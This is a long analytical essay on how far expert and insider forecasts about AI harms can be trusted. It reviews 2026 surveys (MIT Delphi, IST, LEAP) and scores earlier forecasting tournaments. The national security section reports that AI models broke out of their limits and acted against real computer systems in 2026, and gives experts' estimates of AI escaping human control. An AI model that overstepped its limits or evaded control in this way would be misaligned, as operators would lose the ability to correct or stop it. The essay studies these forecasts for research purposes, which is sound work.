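The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, tested this in two tournaments. In May 2020, 86 teams of scientists forecast up to twelve measures of American society, such as life satisfaction, support for each party, and racial bias, month by month for a year. The organisers gave the teams and 802 members of the public the same 39 months of past data. They also ran three simple statistical methods, which used the past average, a straight trend line, and a random walk (a series of steps like those in the past data).

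The scientists were significantly more accurate than the public on four of the twelve measures, though the evidence was strong only for life satisfaction. They beat all three statistical methods on one measure in the first tournament and on five in the second, which began that November with 120 teams. In the second tournament, their errors on political polarisation, a classic subject of social science, were about twice those of the straight-line forecast.

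About half the teams relied on theory or intuition alone, and in the first tournament their forecasts were no better than the public's. Teams that used the past data did beat the public, and simple models did better than complicated ones. A team's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. Teams were more accurate if a member had entered forecasting competitions before or had published research on the topic. Subject knowledge therefore helped, but each of these two factors explained about 1% of the variation in accuracy or less.

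In the scientists' defence, the first forecasts started just as the pandemic was disrupting the trends they had to predict. They did better with six more months of data. But people consult insiders about AI largely because they expect the future to differ from the past, so a year of upheaval is a reasonable test of what insiders can offer.

### When experience can be trusted

Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while his co-author Gary Klein had studied firefighters whose intuition was excellent. They expected to disagree about experts, but agreed that skilled intuition needs two conditions:

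- The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with certain outcomes.
- The person must have had enough practice to learn those cues, with feedback that is quick and clear.

Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes wide agreement since the 1990s that decision-making expertise develops only under conditions that researchers can specify.

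Some neonatal intensive care nurses met both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. They could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. They couldn't say how at first, but when researchers asked them about particular cases, they turned out to be using real signs, some of which no medical or nursing publication had described. Stock traders get feedback every day, but it teaches them little about which shares will rise, because the price already reflects any useful public information.

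Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients were about to develop typhoid. His predictions kept coming true because he checked them by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which gave them the disease.

Weather forecasters meet both conditions when they predict rain, because they do it constantly and soon find out whether they were right. Hammitt and Shlyakhter list them among the few well-calibrated professions. They also cite physicians, who estimated patients' chances of survival reasonably well even though they don't normally put numbers on those chances. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to interview experts with no training in probability.

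The same person can be skilled at one task and poor at another that looks similar. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Auditors are good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm.

AI developers probably get good feedback on their short-term judgements and very little on their long-term ones. A developer who changes how a model learns can often see within weeks whether the change helped. If she forecasts how the model will affect crime over five years, she gets one result, years later, and many other things will have affected crime in the meantime. Her success with training runs may still make her confident in the crime forecast. Kahneman sees this kind of overconfidence in finance professionals and intelligence analysts, whose feedback is similarly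 uneven.

The two conditions apply to intuition, but experts can also reason things out. An engineer can calculate what load would break a new kind of bridge without having seen one fall. Kahneman and Klein go too far when they call accurate long-term political forecasting impossible, since that is hard to reconcile with the nuclear specialists' success over 25 years. Those specialists had very little feedback, but they understood what it takes to build a bomb.

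### Money, reputation and advocacy

Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that financial analysts significantly overestimate how fast companies' earnings will grow. Many people would blame financial incentives, since an analyst may have reasons to please the companies she covers, but she may also have talked herself into liking a company she has studied for years. We can't tell from the size of the error which explanation is right.

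Financial and career interests can affect what insiders say or what they believe. Someone who privately expects slow progress may predict fast progress in front of investors, and would probably answer more honestly in an anonymous survey. But anonymity doesn't remove the bias of someone who sincerely believes a forecast because her career depends on it.

In AI, it's often unclear which way a forecaster's interests would bias her forecast. A founder who is raising money gains if investors expect rapid progress, but if she also faces a new safety law, she gains if officials think the dangers are far off. A campaigner or a safety researcher who depends on grants may gain from alarm. A forecaster's interests are a reason to check her forecast against other people's, but we can't tell from them how much to adjust it. The dates in company leaders' public forecasts have begun to pass, and scoring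 those forecasts is more informative than guessing at the leaders' motives.

The laboratory comparisons also show that removing the interest wouldn't remove the overconfidence. Nobody was paying those laboratories to get a particular answer.

Concern for their reputation can push experts towards caution, as in Gambhir's account of energy, or towards bold claims that get them quoted. Reputation is also a poor guide to accuracy. In a 2011 study, Mark Burgman and colleagues asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of test questions. The experts largely agreed about who the best people were, but their rankings were poor predictors of who did well. Hearing the same names repeatedly during recruitment is therefore weak evidence of skill.

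### People who believed it before they joined

People often enter a field because they already think its subject is important or dangerous. Suppose 1,000 people could become AI safety researchers, and 100 of them expect AI to cause a catastrophe. If 45 of those 100 join the field, and 45 of the other 900 do, half of the new researchers will expect a catastrophe, compared with a tenth of the original group, even though nobody has learned anything new.

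Something like this probably affects real panels. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought experts and superforecasters together in 2022, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The difference shows that the experts were not a cross-section of people who understand the subject, though it doesn't show that the movement caused anyone's forecast.

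Insiders may worry more than other people for good reason, as volcanologists do about volcanoes. Some people join a field because they noticed something true before others did, and those who stay learn more. The more worried researchers in the AI Impacts survey had also thought more about AI risks, but either could have caused the other.

A longer study could help separate the effect of working in the field from the effect of who chooses to enter it. Researchers would ask people for their forecasts when they enter the field and again every year or two. If people who arrived as sceptics grew worried after working on the problem, selection couldn't explain the change. The researchers would also have to keep surveying people who left, because if sceptics leave, the average level of worry among those who remain rises even when nobody has changed their mind.

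Selection can also make a field too optimistic about its technology, because someone who thinks language models are a dead end is unlikely to spend ten years building them. Selection affects generalists too. Superforecasters earned that title mostly by forecasting well on questions about the following year, and people who are good at those questions may be too ready to assume that the more distant future will look like the present.

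### Knowing one part of the question

The number of AI-assisted frauds next year depends on what the models can do, what they cost, how banks check payments, how hard the police investigate, and whether criminals already have something cheaper. A specialist in one of these factors may give it too much weight because she knows it well. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a financial analyst who can judge whether a company will sell its products but not whether its shares are underpriced.

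Kahneman and Klein report that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically refuse to judge matters outside their area. In such jobs, mistakes show quickly and have direct consequences, so people learn where their knowledge ends. By contrast, an AI researcher who gives a confident opinion on labour markets or military strategy seldom faces consequences for being wrong.

Even if organisers ask each specialist only about the part she knows, someone still has to combine the answers, and there may be no expert on the whole question.

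### Why security is harder still

Security practitioners get unreliable feedback because attackers hide, victims often keep quiet, and defenders learn mainly from the attacks they catch. Suppose a company faces 100 attacks in a year, of which 60 are clumsy and 40 are subtle. If its defenders notice 90% of the clumsy attacks and 10% of the subtle ones, they see 54 clumsy attacks and 4 subtle ones. About 93% of the attacks they know about are then clumsy, compared with 60% of all attacks. Twenty years of experience at the same detection rates would not correct this bias.

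Attackers also respond to what defenders do, so a warning that companies act on can look like a false alarm. If companies buy a useless product and nobody happens to attack them, the product looks effective. To score a security forecast fairly, evaluators therefore need to record what people did because of it.

People can develop skill even against an intelligent opponent. Kahneman and Klein count poker and warfare among the environments where people can learn to make better decisions, even though the outcomes are very uncertain. But a poker player finds out within minutes whether she won, and the rules will be the same tomorrow, whereas a security expert may never find out about a theft, and the next generation of AI models may give attackers methods she has never seen.

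Security companies sell protection against the threats they predict, so a company whose product guards AI agents has a commercial incentive to forecast attacks on them. It may also have better records of such attacks than anyone else, because it monitors its customers' systems. Organisers could ask the company for its attack counts, its definition of an attack, and the number of systems it monitors, then get the forecast from someone who isn't selling the product.

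Direct tests of security experts are scarce. Hannes Holm, Teodor Sommestad and colleagues asked experts in several areas of cyber security questions with known answers. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise indicated how well calibrated an expert was, but agreement with the other experts was a moderately good indicator. This finding is useful for choosing a panel, but the study tested the experts' existing knowledge, not their ability to forecast. Agreement could also be misleading where all the experts have the same blind spot, as with the subtle attacks above.

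### What insiders know that others don't

Outsiders are still not a good replacement for insiders. A developer who has seen the test results of an unreleased model can say what the public will learn in three months. Over that short period she is mostly reporting what she has seen, so a generalist can't match her, however skilled with base rates. A security practitioner dealing with a new kind of break-in this week may know about it long before it appears in any database.

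Organisers can also use insiders' understanding of how things work without asking them to predict the future. In energy, experts have been poor at forecasting the cost of new technologies but reliable at judging how complex a design is and how much each installation needs customising, both of which are linked to how quickly costs fall. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (Sievert et al., 2024) describes a method in which experts rate a technology on these features and researchers then look up how fast costs have fallen for technologies with similar ratings. When the researchers checked the method against the past costs of onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, its ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. Overlap is a lenient test, since a wide enough range will overlap with almost anything.

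Something similar might work for AI security. Organisers could ask practitioners which steps of an attack still need a skilled person, rather than how much damage AI will do in 2028. They could also ask how an outsider could tell when a step no longer needs one. To estimate how fast this will change, they could look at how long earlier hacking tools took to spread from experts to ordinary criminals, though nobody has yet shown that these histories are regular enough to rely on.

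### When insider knowledge should help

Insiders should have the largest advantage when they hold relevant evidence that isn't public, when the outcome depends on a mechanism they understand, and when they have made many similar judgements and soon learned how those turned out. The advantage should shrink as the outcome comes to depend on other people's choices, or as more years pass before anyone can check. These invented questions show how much the answer can vary within one field:

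| Question | What insiders can add | How to use them |
|---|---|---|
| Will a model now in training beat a given benchmark score at release? | Partial results, and experience of many earlier models | Give developers most of the weight |
| Which step of a ransomware attack will AI make cheaper next? | Knowledge of how attacks work, with patchy feedback | Ask practitioners, and check their answers against incident data |
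| How many companies will lose over $100 million through AI agents in 2028? | Knowledge of some of the causes | Start from base rates, and ask insiders what might change them |
| Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | Arguments about mechanisms, with no feedback at all | Record everyone's reasons, and don't assume that any group is more accurate |

The hardest case is a developer who has relevant unpublished results but also owns shares in the company, which makes her forecasts hard to trust. An organiser can ask to see the results in confidence and have someone without shares make the forecast. If the company refuses, a short-range forecast from the developer is still useful, because anyone can check it when the model is released within a few months.

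## What do recent studies across several groups predict, and where do the groups differ?

Three studies published in 2026 asked large panels about harm from AI. One was a Delphi study led by MIT, one surveyed American national security practitioners, and one puts new forecasting questions to a standing panel every few months. Most of their forecasts can't be scored yet, but we can check whether the numbers are consistent.

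### The MIT Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 272 experts in 37 countries. The study ran in three rounds between September and November 2025 and covered 24 risks, from discrimination to environmental damage. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

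They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments carry on as they are and add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make realistic, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage that is harder to measure, such as a permanent authoritarian takeover or the global loss of privacy.

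The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity. The percentages are the panel's average probability of catastrophe by late 2030.

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
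| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The intervals show how much the average might change with a different set of similar experts. They overlap so much that the order of the top few risks is uncertain.

The first two risks also overlap in meaning. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to do harm, while "dangerous capabilities" covers abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI's own goals. An AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could fall under either.

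The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn readers not to infer it because the risks are probably correlated. A single disaster could also count under several headings. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%.

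### What the mitigations and the rounds can tell us

The experts expected pragmatic mitigations to reduce the severity of all 24 risks. With these mitigations, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell by more than half for competition and by about two-fifths for power centralization. One panellist explained that the companies developing AI are often also the best placed to benefit from it, which technical safeguards would do little to change.

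These are beliefs about mitigations, not measurements of their effects. The researchers deliberately kept the description short, so one expert may have imagined a few voluntary tests and another a licensing law. High probabilities can also fall further than low ones.

Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. That is a respectable rate for a long survey, but the results could be biased if, for example, experts who found the questions exaggerated were more likely to drop out.

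Saeri and colleagues don't report how much the answers changed between rounds, so we can't tell whether the experts learned from one another or just moved towards the middle. In later rounds, the researchers pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged. The data are public, so other researchers may be able to look into this.

The report doesn't compare stakeholder groups either, and its panel is poorly suited to such a comparison. Of the 227 experts who gave their type of employer, 156 worked at universities or other research organizations, 12 in government and nine at leading AI companies. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so fewer than nine company employees may have rated any particular risk.

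All the experts could answer the question about which three risks concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of them, followed by power centralization at 23.5%. Picking three of the 24 risks at random would have given each 12.5%, so the experts had preferences but were far from united. Relying too much on AI ranked eighth for concern but twentieth for severity. The experts may worry about harms that the severity scale misses, or worry more about risks outside their own specialty.

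### What national security practitioners expect

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 people for *AI and the Future of National Security*, a study for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. They sent 350 invitations through professional networks and snowball recruitment, and collected answers from 30 April to 15 July 2026. About 87% of the respondents had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years.

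According to the report's foreword, a sample of more than 100 was meant to avoid too much bias in either direction, but a larger sample doesn't correct for bias in who accepts an invitation. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that their respondents are probably more interested in AI risks than their colleagues. The survey also received funding from the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

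When respondents ranked the top three threats from AI to US national security, 72% included deliberate misuse by adversaries and 51% included automated disinformation. Fewer included security weaknesses in AI systems or people gradually handing control to AI (39% each).

#### Cyber and nuclear questions

Forty-two respondents, mostly cybersecurity experts, answered the optional section on cyber. Of these, 88% expected AI to bring significant or transformational improvements to defence, but 57% expected it to shift the balance towards attackers. These answers are compatible because defenders can improve a lot and still fall behind if attackers improve faster.

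But 57% of 42 is only 24 people. Even if the 42 were a random sample, chance alone could move the figure by about 15 points either way, so we can't be sure that most such experts expect attackers to have the advantage. The experts agreed more about the most serious danger, with 90% rating AI-assisted discovery and exploitation of software flaws as a high or critical risk.

Only 28% of the cyber respondents were somewhat confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that went beyond its assigned task, and none were highly confident. Almost half said the chance of regaining control depended entirely on how the system was built and deployed.

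Another optional section, also with 42 respondents, covered nuclear weapons. Half thought the risks of using AI in nuclear command and control outweighed the benefits, while 21% viewed it positively. The respondents' main fears were that an AI would give mistaken or ambiguous advice and that people under time pressure would trust it too much. In written answers, they worried more about an accidental nuclear war than about a deliberate strike.

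In the main survey, 96% of respondents said that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, which is a value judgement rather than a forecast.

#### Loss of control and catastrophe

The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but respondents disagreed widely, with the middle half of answers running from 15% to 75%. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a press release about the survey, misreports the median as the share of respondents who expected this to happen.

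Among respondents, 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. A majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1%.

Of the survey's 111 respondents, 56 gave usable answers about both the risk of catastrophe and the highest risk they would accept in exchange for American leadership in AI. Among those 56, 61% (about 34 people) put the risk at or above their limit. Some of the 34 chose the same range for both, such as 1% to 5%, so their estimates could be slightly below their limits. About 25 people clearly put the risk above their limit. The other 55 respondents may well feel the same way, but we can't tell from the survey.

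In July and August 2026, AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed several incidents in which AI models had broken out of their limits and acted against real computer systems. Tkeshelashvili said in the press release that the incidents all happened after the survey closed and would surely have influenced the results. The report says only that they "surfaced" in those months. Either way, the respondents answered without this news, so their answers can serve as a baseline for a later survey. Asking the same people again would help, because otherwise a change in the answers could come from recruiting different respondents.

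### LEAP: asking the same panel repeatedly

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is designed to survey the same people more than once. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, launched it with 339 experts in four groups: computer scientists, AI industry staff, economists and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions. Recent survey waves have covered robotics, the economy, security and geopolitics, and the use of AI in AI development.

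The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) presents Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. In one question, respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public.

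It is unusual for superforecasters to be more worried than experts. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which experts often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters did. An accident that kills 50 people is less extreme than human extinction, so the two groups may disagree mostly about the worst cases. The public's low figure is evidence against the idea that forecasters become calmer about AI as they learn more.

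Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. IST respondents put more emphasis on adversaries, but IST asked about threats to national security, which brings enemies to mind.

#### A question that nearly resolved

Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The order didn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models.

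The forecast that governments would soon begin to restrict powerful models still hasn't come true, though someone who made it could reasonably feel vindicated. Organizers have to apply the scoring rules strictly, since otherwise they could decide after the fact which forecasters were right. They can also record near misses like this one to show readers what the score leaves out.

#### Cybercrime losses

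For 2025, people and companies reported to the FBI that they had lost nearly $21 billion to cyber-enabled crime, about twice the $10.3 billion reported for 2022. Wave 9 respondents were asked what these losses would be if AI progress through 2030 were slow or rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

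| Year | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The forecast for losses in 2031 is 52% higher with rapid progress than with slow progress, but both forecasts fall between two simple extrapolations of past losses. Losses grew by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. If they kept growing at that rate, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031, well above the median forecast for rapid progress. If they instead rose by the same dollar amount each year, they would reach about $42 billion, slightly below the forecast for slow progress.

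So the experts expect growth to slow in percentage terms even if AI becomes as capable as the best humans. They may be right, since banks and police also adapt, and the past trend covers only three years. They also gave a one-in-four chance of a worse result, at least $93 billion, in the rapid scenario. These forecasts will be fairly easy to check if the FBI keeps publishing comparable figures, although changes in how many victims report crimes would affect those figures.

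#### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

Wave 9 also included a question about a much larger disaster, in which AI causes more than 10% of humanity, roughly 800 million people today, to die within five years.

| By the end of | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarizes this as a fivefold increase, which fits the later dates. The increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold, but it is hard to know how seriously to take the difference between a median of 0.08% and, say, 0.2%.

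Forecasters on both sides agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. Some doubted that a disaster would reach catastrophic scale, because smaller ones would first push governments to act. Others thought AI was becoming so widespread that it was hard to imagine a catastrophe that didn't involve it. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow scenario.

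Asking experts about two scenarios separates disagreement over how fast AI will improve from disagreement over how dangerous a given level of AI would be. Two experts might both give a 5% chance of catastrophe under rapid progress but report very different overall risks because only one thinks rapid progress is likely. If they were asked only for the overall risk, they would seem to disagree about the dangers more than they do.

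### How much do the groups really agree?

The MIT and IST panels both put deliberate misuse near the top of their concerns. Their percentages aren't comparable, because the MIT panel chose from 24 risks and the IST panel chose from a different list. Still, it looks encouraging that two separate groups reached a similar view.

The groups partly overlapped, however. Tkeshelashvili, who led the IST survey, and Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, whose cyber risk models appeared earlier, are both contributing authors on the MIT study. Many of that study's contributing authors also served on its panel. Two of the IST survey's four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP. As with SaferAI's two studies, this overlap makes agreement between the panels weaker evidence than it seems.

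The clearest differences between groups come from LEAP, because experts, superforecasters and the public all answered the same question. Comparisons across the three studies are much weaker, as their estimates of serious harm show.

| Who answered | Harm from AI | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Median of 62% |
| MIT panel | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm, from dangerous capabilities alone | Late 2030 | Mean of 21.5%, or 12% with mitigations |
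| IST practitioners | 10 million deaths | 2050 | 26% of them gave at least a 10% chance |
| LEAP experts | Deaths of more than 10% of humanity | 2050 | Median of 1% (slow progress) or 5% (rapid) |

The IST figure is the share of people who chose a high probability, so it can't be compared directly with the LEAP and MIT figures, which are all probabilities. Two of those probabilities seem to conflict.

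### Why is the MIT estimate so high?

To compare LEAP's 62% with the MIT estimate, we need a figure for about the same date. In Wave 9, the experts gave a 50% chance that the event would happen by 2035, assuming it happens at all. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports a one-in-four chance by 2031, but does not make clear whether this figure rests on the same assumption.

It probably does. The overall chance by 2035 is about half of 62%, or 31%. If the overall chance by 2031 were already 25%, only six percentage points would be left for the next four years, which would be a strange forecast. If the one-in-four chance is conditional, the overall chance by 2031 is about 0.25 × 62%, or roughly 15%. (This is an approximation, because multiplying two medians doesn't necessarily give the median of the experts' own products.)

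The MIT panel's 21.5% is higher than LEAP's 15%, although it should be lower. Any event that killed a million people would also pass LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths, and both studies use $100 billion as the threshold for financial harm. LEAP also counts every kind of AI event, while the 21.5% covers only one of 24 risks. LEAP's slightly later deadline should also raise its figure.

#### Averages and medians

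Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very high answers can pull up, whereas LEAP reports medians.

The confidence interval suggests that a minority of high answers raised the MIT mean of 21.5%. If all 120 panellists who claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities rated the risk, an interval of 16.9–26.4% implies a standard deviation of about 27 points. Because answers can't go below zero, they could only vary that much around 21.5% if some were far above it.

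For example, ten experts who answered 2%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 80% would have almost the same mean and spread as the real panel, but their median would be 10%. The real median may be different, but anyone can calculate it from the public data before quoting the 21.5% mean beside a LEAP forecast.

#### The scenario

The 21.5% also assumes that nobody adds new measures against AI risks. LEAP's question about the 50-death event didn't include that assumption, so its forecasters could allow for new laws and better safeguards. With pragmatic mitigations, the MIT panel's figure falls to 12%, below LEAP's 15%.

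Either the scenario or the difference between means and medians could therefore reverse the order of the two numbers, but the MIT estimate would still be surprisingly high. Events that kill 50 people should be much more common than events that kill a million, and the MIT panel gave four other risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations.

#### What counts as harm

The MIT scale includes harms that LEAP's question leaves out. If AI helped a government establish permanent authoritarian rule without killing 50 people or destroying $100 billion, that outcome could count as a catastrophe on the MIT scale but not under LEAP's question.

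Intangible harms probably explain more of the estimates for some risks than for others. It's hard to see how false information alone would kill a million people in five years, so the 12.8% probability for that risk may largely reflect damage to trust and democracy. But dangerous capabilities and weapons, which have the highest probabilities, more naturally suggest deaths and financial losses, so intangible harms are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

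Gradual losses may matter as much as a single disaster. LEAP asked about an event, while the MIT panel rated the severity of harm over five years. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes a panellist who objected that if 200 graphic designers each lost a year's income of $50,000, the damage would already exceed $1 million, the threshold for "substantial" harm. By the same method, two million such losses would total $100 billion, which is catastrophic on the MIT scale even if no single disaster caused them.

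Cybercrime losses could add up in the same way. Even under LEAP's forecast for slow progress, losses reported to the FBI would total more than $100 billion between 2026 and 2029. AI wouldn't cause all of those losses, but an expert who added up several years of losses worldwide could easily reach the catastrophic threshold. Another expert who imagined a single terrible attack might consider that threshold almost impossible to reach.

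#### Who took part

The remaining explanation is that the MIT panel was more worried to begin with. Some of its members nominated themselves through a public form, and others came through snowball recruitment. Of the 826 people whom the researchers invited directly or through colleagues' nominations, 163 (20%) completed the survey, and they may have been more worried than the rest.

The experts also chose which risks to rate and may have specialized in the ones that alarmed them most. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

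Self-selection is more obvious in a February 2026 survey of 59 AI safety leaders, so their answers shouldn't simply be averaged with those of broader panels.

LEAP's relatively low figure doesn't seem to come from unusually calm experts. The same one-in-four calculation turns its superforecasters' 70% into about 17% by 2031, close to the experts' 15%. The MIT panel's recruitment is therefore plausibly part of the explanation, but both LEAP groups answered LEAP's question rather than the MIT panel's, so the wording could still be responsible.

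A fairly cheap experiment could test whether the difference between the LEAP and MIT answers comes from the questions or from the people answering them. Organizers could randomly give half of one panel the LEAP question and the other half the MIT scale, then compare the medians. If the half with the MIT scale gave much higher answers, the difference would come from the question.

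## How have expert forecasts about AI compared with what happened?

Most of the forecasts made in 2026 have not yet resolved, but several older sets have started to. AI passed capability tests sooner than almost everyone expected, and in the best-documented comparison, experts underestimated the pace of progress by less than superforecasters did. Forecasts of harm are much harder to judge because so few have resolved.

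### A tournament that ended just before ChatGPT

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. Its 169 participants were either experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, or superforecasters with good records on short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) presents them as groups with different claims to knowledge of humanity's future.

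*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others in their own group, then worked in teams that mixed experts with superforecasters, and finally read another team's arguments before settling on an answer. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and arguments that helped other people forecast better.

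The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the experts gave 12% and the superforecasters 2.1%. The two groups wrote millions of words of argument over four months, but their forecasts hardly moved closer together.

Nobody can score those estimates yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) covers all 38. Four of them were about how well AI would do on well-known tests, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

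| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the experts' Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, where lower is better. Both groups did much worse than if they had answered 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25.

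The evidence for the experts' lead is also weaker than it looks, because all four results came from the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models. Multiplying the four ratios between the groups' probabilities gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this assumes the results are independent. If that improvement was a single surprise, the odds are closer to those from any one result, between 2 and 4 to 1.

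Judging forecasts against a list of rapid advances also makes people who tend to expect rapid advances look more accurate. The tournament's questions about climate technology help correct for this, because progress there was slow. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

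On all these questions, experts expected more from the technology than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. A plausible reason for their higher expectations is that each field attracts people who believe in its technology. But the energy experts in the previous decade's cost studies were too pessimistic, so it isn't safe to assume that experts are generally too optimistic about their own field's technology.

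#### The result across all topics

On the 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the tournament's third percentile.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which favored the formulas. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough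 to beat the no-change formula but not the trend formula.

The organisers had also hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose estimates of extinction to believe, but accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk, whether from AI or anything else.

This makes sense if we split the risk into the chance that AI becomes very powerful soon and the chance that very powerful AI causes a catastrophe. The experts' better forecasts about mathematics tests are weak evidence that they understood the first part, and almost no evidence about the second.

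Other questions in the tournament resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The test is clear, but it depends on one person's opinion.

### Researchers' dates keep moving closer

AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey of AI researchers, has been asking similar questions since 2016. The forecasts from the first round, which had 352 respondents, were reasonably accurate. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the forecast milestones with what had happened since, and finds that the researchers were too early on six and too late on six, usually by a small margin. They correctly predicted that in 2019 AI would play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker.

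AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises the result as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that the team invited 19,874 researchers who had published at leading venues, that about 10% responded, and that the team then removed people it had invited by mistake.

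The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. That date was 2061 in the 2016 round and 2047 in the 2023 round. For the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098, so the odd gap between tasks and occupations seen in earlier rounds remains.

Nobody can say yet whether 2042 is right, but three revisions in a row towards earlier dates suggest that the earlier forecasts were too late. Forecasters who use all the evidence they have are already allowing for any change they can foresee, so their next revision should be about as likely to be later as earlier. The revisions are weak evidence, though, because much of the movement came in a single year, just after ChatGPT appeared, and each round surveyed different people.

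The exact dates also depend on how analysts fit and combine the answers, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

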